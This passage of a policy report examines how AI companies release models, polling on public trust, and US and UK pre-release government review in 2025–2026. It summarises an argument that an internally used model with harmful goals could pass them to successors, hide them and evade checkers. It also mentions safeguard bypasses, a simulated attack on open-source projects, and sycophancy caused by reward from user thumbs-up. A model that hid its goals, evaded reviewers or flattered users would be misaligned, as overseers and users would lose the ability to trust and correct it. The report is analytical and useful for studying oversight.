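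OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout, whereas Northern States Power took years to change its approach. But the updated ChatGPT had already given advice to people who asked for it that weekend.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from most users' menus. It had already decided to replace a confusing list of models with one system that would choose the right model for each question. Many users had no warning that the model they used every day would be removed.

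Users immediately protested the removal of GPT-4o on social media, and again the next day in a public question session with Altman. Some had built the model into their work. Others missed its warmth, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. OpenAI hadn't treated the removal as a major decision, but for these users it was the most important part of the launch.

Altman promised on 8 August that paying users could keep GPT-4o, and by 12 August the model was back on their menus by default. He said that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake, and that if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, it would give "plenty of notice".

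On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though that is probably still hundreds of thousands of people. It also said that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. Some of these users protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its plan.

The August protest won GPT-4o's users about six more months, better notice and some influence on its successors. But the users had no power to refuse the retirement, so OpenAI at most consulted them, and only after it had acted.

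### Sora 2 and copyright holders

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that generates video, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the results. It had decided that the app could show real people only if they agreed, but could show copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told film studios and talent agencies about the rule on characters in the week or so before the launch.

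Videos of famous cartoon and game characters spread within hours. On 3 October, Altman announced that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, closer to the rule for real people, and that OpenAI would try to share revenue with those who took part. On 6 October the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, said that OpenAI, not the studios, was responsible for preventing infringement.

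OpenAI again acted very quickly, in three days, but it changed only the terms on which characters could appear. Later that month, a Japanese trade group whose members include Studio Ghibli asked the company to stop training its models on members' work without permission. The group argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, so a chance to object afterwards isn't enough. By then OpenAI had already trained Sora 2, which changing the app's rules could not undo.

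### How far the pattern fits

All these decisions began much as O'Hare and colleagues described. A small group inside the company settled the plan, and the public learned the details when the product appeared. The studios heard about Sora 2's rules in advance, but only as a settled plan.

The "defend" part of the pattern fits much less well. OpenAI gave way within days in all three cases from 2025, whereas utilities defended their plans for years, and it admitted mistakes over both GPT-4o decisions. It had little reason to defend its plans because they were easy to change. With Astra, it also delayed the release before anyone outside could have forced it to.

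These three cases are well known partly because OpenAI reversed itself, so we can't tell from them how often companies ignore objections. The objectors also had unusual power over OpenAI, because ChatGPT's users can cancel their subscriptions and film studios can sue. The volunteers who maintain open-source software can do neither, though they would suffer if a model attacked their projects as Astra did in the UK institute's simulation. Quick reversals may protect customers and large companies much better than they protect everyone else.

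### Releasing in steps and learning from use

AI companies can't foresee how people will use a general-purpose model, which gives them a principled reason not to settle everything before launch. Altman made this case in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that gradual releases give people and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it, and let the company correct its mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low.

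Astra's system card describes tests that depended on OpenAI having released earlier models. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from real conversations that those models had handled badly. It also tested Astra's accuracy on answers that users had reported as wrong, and checked that tricks people had used to get around older safeguards no longer worked.

Staged release applies the same idea within a single launch. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of security specialists, hoping to offer similar abilities to all users once its safeguards were strong enough. It also releases some models in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the more restricted form, is for general use.

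A developer can learn from one stage of a release only if it lasts long enough to change the next. Astra's first stage was too short for this, since OpenAI announced the second on the same day, promising the model to all paying users "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The release of Astra's most advanced hacking abilities is a better example of staging, because OpenAI gave them to a small group of testers first and planned to widen access as its safeguards improved.

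The GPT-4o update complicates the companies' argument. OpenAI noticed the problem partly because of users' reactions, as the argument predicts, but user feedback had also helped cause it. OpenAI had trained the update to favor answers that earned a thumbs-up, and later concluded that this had probably encouraged flattery. Users in the small trial had also liked the updated model. Learning from use can therefore show a company what pleases people in the moment, which may not be good for them.

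Learning from use also differs from consultation in who bears the risk. When Northern States Power asked its task force about four sites, nobody had to live beside the plant while the members considered them. A flaw in a model can harm people before they have a chance to report it, and someone who never uses the model may have no obvious way to report one.

### The argument against delay

If launching too early is risky, waiting might seem the safe choice. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, disputes this. Its author is mainly worried that an AI with harmful goals, or a few people in control of an AI, could take over the world. The argument goes like this:

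1. AI companies use their newest models internally, before the public gets them, to help build even more capable ones.
2. If a model with harmful goals does this work, it may pass those goals on to its successor.
3. A safety check just before the successor's public release would then come too late, because the successor might be able to hide its goals or get around the people checking it.
4. Meanwhile, the delay widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Governments and the public have less time to react, and a few people hold more of the power.

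The author therefore recommends delaying a public release only if the company also slows its development and internal use of the model. Giving a model to selected partners doesn't solve the problem, because it provides few of the benefits of a full release. The author criticises the delays to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 on these grounds.

It also gives several objections to its own argument. A delay probably reduces the short-term risk of someone using a new model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A public release also lets competitors use the model in their own research, which could speed up the race, and the author thinks this may be the strongest reason to wait. Delaying releases could also be a first step towards slowing development itself. One reader replied that slowing development is the natural conclusion of the argument, and another thought that models inside the company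 were the much greater danger.

The argument is a good reason not to judge a company's caution by its release dates alone. It is a weaker case for releasing quickly, because a company can tell the public what its model can do without selling access to it, as OpenAI partly did with Astra in August. The author would presumably reply that people take a new ability seriously only when they can try it themselves, which is plausible but hard to test. Astra also met part of the author's condition, since OpenAI slowed some of its training as well as the release.

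All of this is consistent with consulting people early. The author is worried about secrecy, and a company that discussed its plans before training would be less secretive than one that only released the model promptly.

### Whether to tell people beforehand

In a 2023 survey, even experts who wanted AI companies to be very cautious gave only lukewarm support to warning people in advance. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May to rate 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 51 replied.

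| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assessing risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.39 |
| Staged deployment | 1.3 |
| Notifying affected parties before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notifying a government body before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notifying other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

Notifying affected parties was among the five lowest-rated practices, though its rating of 0.9 is still close to "somewhat agree". Many of the experts seem to have been unsure, since 22 per cent answered "I don't know" and 17 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents from civil society rated it higher (1.3) than those from AI companies or universities (0.8 each), but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

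Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Some may have wondered who counts as affected by a model that anyone can use. Utilities hardly have this problem, because they can identify their neighbours on a map. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and the survey is more than three years old, so opinions may well have changed. Notification is also a modest requirement. The film studios had some notice of Sora 2 but got better terms only after the launch.

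## What surveys show about public trust in AI companies

In a survey of Americans by Anthropic (2026), 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any group listed. The figures were 19 per cent for state and local government, 20 per cent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 per cent for independent experts.

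Anthropic paid for the survey, and the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 or over from its online panel in November and December 2025. The sponsorship is of little concern for this result because an AI company has little reason to overstate distrust of AI companies. Trusting a company to make decisions about AI is close to believing that it has the right to make them, so the answers probably reflect views about legitimacy as well as trust.

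### How the question changes the answer

AI companies did better than the federal government in a survey with a different question, about who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes the survey, which the polling company Morning Consult conducted with 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026. Each group's score was the share of people who trusted it minus the share who distrusted it. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and the federal government −28. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because someone may fear that the government would use AI to spy on people and still prefer it to the companies as a judge of what the companies should build.

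Morning Consult also tracks whether people trust particular brands to do the right thing, and ten leading AI brands had a positive average score of 8.5 in April 2026. One likely reason is that some of the brands, such as Microsoft Copilot and Apple Intelligence, carry the names of companies people have known for decades. However, about three quarters of Americans don't know Anthropic or have no view of it. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that bad news affects people without clear views more than good news does, so a company this little known could lose a lot of trust over one badly handled release.

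The answers a poll offers also affect its results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls about AI in general. When Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 9 per cent said it does more good. In a Quinnipiac University poll without a middle answer, 34 per cent expected more good and 55 per cent more harm. More people were negative than positive in all five polls.

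Roser used only polls that recruit people at random and left out panels that anyone can join, because these can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 per cent agreed. People also choose to join YouGov's panel, and a very large sample doesn't correct for the bias this can cause. Anthropic's figure of 15 per cent is therefore less precise than its margin of error of 0.6 points suggests, but it would have to be more than 35 points too low for most Americans to trust AI companies with these decisions.

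### Trust rose until 2025, then slipped

The longest series comes from Bentley University and Gallup, which ask "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (wording from Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*). In 2023, 21 per cent answered "some" or "a lot". The share rose in 2024 and reached 31 per cent in 2025, according to Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 27 per cent by May 2026.

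Trust fell much more among adults under 30. The share who expressed trust dropped from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Gallup calls the overall decline slight, but it is probably real, since each year's sample included more than 3,000 people.

However, "businesses" covers every company that uses AI, including banks that screen loan applications and shops with chatbots, so the series is only indirect evidence about trust in the companies that build frontier models.

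Morning Consult's tracking is more relevant, and it shows a similar turn a few months later. The average score for the ten AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Over the year to April 2026, xAI lost 5.5 points and OpenAI lost 2.2, but Anthropic gained 1.4 and Google's Gemini gained 6.

International surveys collected in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) suggest that low trust is partly specific to the United States. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 54 per cent of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was lowest in the United States, at 31 per cent, and highest in Singapore, at 81 per cent. Wording matters here as well, since 44 per cent of Americans told Pew that they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos also found that, across all the countries, 48 per cent of people in 2025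 trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 50 per cent in 2023.

The differences between countries are even larger for a single product. In Morning Consult's tracking, ChatGPT's trust score in 2026 was about 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 22 in Germany, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Over the previous year, the score had risen in India, Brazil and Germany and fallen in the United States, Canada and Australia. OpenAI releases ChatGPT's models in much the same way everywhere, so how it releases them can hardly explain these gaps by itself. The way models are released could still matter more in countries where people expect companies to consult them.

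### What people want before a release

Large majorities of Americans want someone other than the developer to check a powerful model before its release. The highest figure comes from *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company Verasight sponsored itself and ran on 18 and 19 June 2026. In it, 89 per cent supported requiring an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky one.

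In a poll published in May by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 71 per cent of Republican voters preferred mandatory AI testing, 17 per cent voluntary testing and 12 per cent release without testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on AI policy, asked about oversight in many ways. It put all the questions to the same 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, so differences between the answers can't come from differences between samples. The table gives the percentages from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Where voters chose between two policies, "against" means they chose the alternative.

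| What the institute asked | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a serious risk of losing control of AI, which Congress should address? | 84 | 7 | 10 |
| Required safety measures, or no regulation of AI systems? | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| A bill that makes companies test powerful systems before release? | 71 | 13 | 16 |
| Formal review before release, or action mainly after problems occur? | 68 | 20 | 12 |
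| Required government review, or voluntary review? | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| A formal safety review before release? | 65 | 19 | 15 |
| Government testing for national security risks? | 59 | 23 | 18 |

The first question drew the most agreement, but it combined a claim about danger with a demand for action and gave no argument against either. The alternative in the second was no rules for AI systems, which few people want. The institute gave arguments for and against the proposals in the third, sixth and seventh rows, and support for them was lower.

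Much of the gap between Verasight's 89 per cent and these results comes from people who were unsure. Verasight reports four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, which add up to 100 per cent, with nobody unsure. If we leave out the unsure voters in the institute's survey, support for the testing bill rises from 71 to 85 per cent, and support for government testing from 59 to 72 per cent.

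Who does the checking may also matter. Verasight asked about independent reviewers, and independent experts were the most trusted group in Anthropic's survey. Government testing had the least support in the institute's survey, with 56 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans backing it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer required review to voluntary review, so some may have wanted more oversight but not from the Trump administration.

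The order of the questions may also have raised support. The question about government testing is number 11 in the institute's published list, while the testing bill is number 31, after many questions that mention bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also notes that its sample came from opt-in panels. These problems don't threaten the basic result, because oversight won by at least five to two in each of eight questions about it. But campaigners and opponents can accurately quote poll results as far apart as 89 and 59 per cent.

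People agree much more on the need for AI oversight than on who should provide it. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults through a panel run by their employer, the research organisation RAND. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or higher. Yet when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and 56 per cent of those asked said they didn't know enough to have an opinion, while 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic.

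These questions are about review by experts or officials. They don't measure whether people want a say of their own before a release, as the neighbours of some power plants had under open planning.

### Would a pause raise trust?

Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) comes closest to addressing whether a different way of releasing models would change people's trust. Just Capital, which tells companies what the public expects of them, surveyed 1,000 American adults online on 18 August 2026. Seventy-two per cent supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each release. Fifty-one per cent said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, and 55 per cent said the same of AI models. Most of those who said they would trust the companies more expected a small increase, and only 18 per cent said their trust would increase a lot.

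This is weak evidence of what a pause would do. People were predicting their own feelings, which is hard, and a question about more careful evaluation is likely to get a favourable answer. Even among people who opposed a pause, 31 per cent said it would increase their trust in the companies. Some of them may have meant it, but others were probably just agreeing with an idea that sounded reasonable.

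A real pause also comes with a reason, which may be alarming. On the day of the survey, OpenAI publicly explained its pause in training after the Hugging Face incident. Someone who read the explanation might think better of OpenAI for pausing, but also worse of it because the pause was needed.

People also don't always act on their good intentions. When the Groningen psychologists invited students to a meeting about the lecture plan, few signed up. And someone who says a pause would raise their trust may never hear that one took place. The siting experiments avoided part of this problem because they didn't ask people to predict how their opinions would change.

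### Do releases lower trust?

No known study has measured trust in an AI company before and after a particular release. Researchers have randomly assigned people to read about different ways of making decisions about wind farms and carbon storage, but no known study has done this for AI releases. So there is no direct evidence on whether announcing finished decisions erodes trust in AI companies.

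The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring public trust before and after a release. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,241 randomly recruited Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview came between the two surveys. The share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42 per cent in the first survey and 39 per cent in the second, a difference well within chance. The survey could detect changes of opinion, since it found that opposition to new data centres rose by 12 points. But the centre didn't ask about trust in AI companies, and other events in those four months could also have affected the answers.

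As another rough check, Morning Consult's tracking shows that average trust in AI brands was still rising in the months when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, took GPT-4o away from its users and launched Sora 2. These disputes evidently didn't lower trust in the industry enough to stop the rise. They could still have lowered trust in OpenAI, but its loss of 2.2 points over a full year can't be tied to any one of them.

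Quinnipiac found that 76 per cent of Americans thought companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In Morning Consult's May survey, 33 per cent agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns, 31 per cent that they generally move too fast, and 23 per cent that they force their products on consumers. Only 13 per cent agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks.

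We would expect complaints like these if decide-announce-defend were damaging trust. But as with the neighbours of wind farms, distrust may instead be causing the complaints, because people who already distrust a company tend to think it secretive.

### Other reasons for low trust

Fear of job losses is probably the strongest rival explanation for distrust of AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, 64 per cent of people worried that AI would displace jobs, and this was the most common fear in every state. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 62 to 75 per cent, and their trust in businesses' use of AI fell sharply over the same year. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, but a young person who expects AI to take entry-level jobs has a reason to distrust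 the industry, however it handles its releases.

Misinformation was the most common complaint about AI companies in Morning Consult's survey, at 39 per cent, just ahead of the threat to jobs. Laughlin points out that average trust in AI brands began to fall in late 2025, amid news of layoffs attributed to AI, chatbots implicated in mental health and privacy incidents, and the spread of deepfakes. These events may have contributed to the fall, but its timing is also consistent with many other explanations.

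Some of the distrust has little to do with AI. In 2025, Bentley University and Gallup found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, not far below the 43 per cent who trusted them to act in society's best interest. The earlier rise in trust may not have been about AI either. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose by ten points between 2023 and 2025, but the share who thought businesses had a positive impact on people's lives also rose by ten points between 2022 and 2025. Still, AI is the tenth most distrusted of the 198 categories that Morning Consult tracks, slightly behind hard seltzers and slightly ahead of social media.

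Politics also matters. In the annual Axios Harris poll (Axios, 2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Morning Consult's average for AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. Supporters of both parties saw the same releases, so the releases alone can't explain the growing gap. Gallup's series fits this account less well, because trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell more among Republicans, from 41 to 35 per cent, than among other groups.

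In September and early October 2026, people who had resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticised the companies. Their warnings came too late to explain the declines that pollsters had measured by May, and may not have turned people against AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably in a survey on 1 to 5 October. A month earlier, the figures were 42 and 51 per cent.

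But people who like AI can still worry about it. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In another poll, reported on 8 October, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). None of these autumn polls measured trust in the companies.

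### People use AI without trusting its makers

More Americans are using AI despite low trust in the companies that make it, so that distrust may not show up in sales. The share who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026, according to Morning Consult. The share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent in November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) described AI companies and their leaders as disliked, even though many people regularly used AI, including for questions about their health.

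Growth in AI use may have paused. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent between early 2026 and the summer. It fell in every age group, so students being on holiday can't fully explain the drop.

Using a product requires some trust that it works, but not much trust in the company's intentions. In Morning Consult's survey, 31 per cent agreed that AI companies make information easier to get, while 12 per cent agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. Similarly, people who fought a power line went on buying electricity. They had little choice, whereas a ChatGPT user can switch to another chatbot or do without. Continued use is therefore slightly better evidence of trust for AI than it was for electricity.

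It is unclear whether heavy users are happier with the pace of releases. Anthropic found that people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did and were less inclined to slow AI development. Nine months later, Just Capital found the opposite about pace, as 78 per cent of daily users favoured pausing or slowing development. The two surveys defined heavy users differently, and Just Capital tied the pause to more careful evaluation, which may be what regular users want. In Anthropic's survey, support for a government role in AI was about the same among heavy users (74 per cent) as among the public (71 per cent).

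## Review of AI models by governments and selected partners before release

Large majorities of Americans want someone outside the company to check a powerful AI model before its release. Governments and other outsiders already review leading American models before release, but they depend mostly on the companies' cooperation and publish little. In June 2026 the US government went further, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two new models three days after their launch and then asking OpenAI to limit the first release of a new model.

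### Who examines a model, and on what terms

The main American reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, the first of which date from August 2024. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations before release, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed (NIST, 2026), which lets the testers see what the model itself can do.

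CAISI could not insist on any of this because the United States had no legal authority to require such reviews, as Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) noted in May. The public has also seen less of CAISI's work since June, when officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

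The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before launch, as it did with OpenAI's Astra, and its findings are sometimes more modest than a company's claims. Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability. According to Tom's Hardware, the institute agreed that the model was the most capable at cybersecurity tasks but found that it didn't dramatically outperform others on every test.

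Companies also invite private evaluators, often for a very short time. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with Astra. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. If the companies keep this promise, evaluators will have more time but no more power. The paper concludes that at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything".

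Finally, some customers get a model early. They use it for their own work, and any faults they report are a by-product.

| Who | Access | Time before general release | What they publish | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Models, often with safeguards removed | About six weeks for GPT-5.6 | Little since June 2026 | None by statute, but it can use other powers, such as export controls |
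| UK AI Security Institute | Models and their safeguards, if the company agrees | Some weeks for Claude Fable 5 | Some results, partly through system cards | None |
| Private evaluators | Whatever the company offers | Three days for Apollo with Astra | Findings, often through system cards | None |
| Chosen customers | A working model, for their own use | 13 days for GPT-5.6 | Lessons they are free to share | None |

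### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made the most ambitious use of chosen customers. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 unnamed others. The company offered them up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

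By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

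This is a sensible rule, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But Anthropic also applied the rule itself and described no way for a rejected organisation to appeal. Because the rule is based on the number of people affected, it favours large organisations, which can usually afford good security staff already. A rural hospital may be in more danger, though it would benefit if one of the chosen partners fixed the software it uses.

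Anthropic says that conversations with industry and governments influenced how it expanded the project. Its partners therefore had some influence over who got access next. The company did not describe asking them, or anyone else, whether to build such a model.

### The executive order of 2 June

The US government was meanwhile working out its own process. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), President Trump planned to sign a broader order on AI in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. If their objections were the reason, the industry influenced the rules while they were still easy to change, as the public can under open planning.

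Trump signed the narrower version on 2 June. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process, which works roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this decision are classified.
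2. A developer can ask whether its model counts, even while the model is still under development.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

In the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release as news reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer. The review also covers only hacking, not job losses, which were the most common fear in Anthropic's survey of Americans.

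The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, a clause that became important within weeks. The clause is narrower than a ban because it limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

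### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government, the UK institute and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. According to The Information, officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them about the planned release (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* summarises its reporting).

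On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

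The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do everything in the report. It still strengthened the safeguard, which now also blocks more harmless requests.

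On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

GAO listed misunderstandings between companies and regulators among the reasons for siting conflicts, and this episode looks like such a misunderstanding. Anthropic had consulted officials early but heard the objection only after the launch, when acting on it meant cutting off every customer. The early talks apparently could not prevent this because no one had settled which officials could speak for the government or how serious a flaw had to be before they would act. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others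 to draft a scale for judging how serious a flaw is.

Almost everything known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look small. The company reports, for example, that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI would be a better source, but it had reportedly stopped publishing.

Without published reasons, it is also hard to rule out a political motive. In February the Defense Department threatened Anthropic for refusing to remove limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Decoder suggests that this quarrel probably contributed to the withdrawal. No public evidence confirms this, and the government's similar request to OpenAI soon afterwards counts somewhat against it.

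### GPT-5.6 and the question of permission

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. OpenAI had by then been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, which it did not name, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

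OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials chose customers. They told WIRED that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Meanwhile, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July.

Altman told OpenAI employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was accepting the limits because this seemed the surest way to a wide release within weeks, but objected that they kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against attacks.

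A White House official denied reports that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios for its *Scoop* on the wider launch, adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

Other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Altman's memo described the government approving access "on a customer by customer basis". According to The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn OpenAI against going ahead until more agencies had signed off. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

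The official was probably right that OpenAI did not legally need approval for GPT-5.6, since no known rule required it. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best model off the market, so in practice OpenAI would have been reckless to treat it as optional. The denial also makes it harder for the public to hold anyone responsible, because officials can say the decision was not theirs and OpenAI can say it only did what they asked.

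### The unpublished framework

The executive order's voluntary process was supposed to replace this improvisation with known rules. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later. *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. But the White House decided not to publish the framework. Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so researchers and US allies have to guess what it contains.

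The leading developers may not have seen much of the framework in advance either. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the briefing, although Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the June order.

The public doesn't know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are (Fortune, 2026). One leaked detail is that the framework would exempt open-weight models, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models were less capable than the best closed ones, so the exemption may make little difference at first. But a developer can't take back weights that people have copied, so a check before release matters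 more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

Critics on the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that secrecy helps the biggest companies, because they have read the rules while most open-source developers have not. A small company can hardly prepare for a test without knowing what it covers. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

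Anthropic's rules for access have become easier to follow. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its models' hacking abilities, and the original Glasswing partners are moving to one of these levels. In November, the company released its next version as two models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the one for vetted security and life science organisations, while everyone else gets Fable 5.2. This split, which began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, is now Anthropic's normal way of releasing its strongest models.

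### What companies must disclose by law

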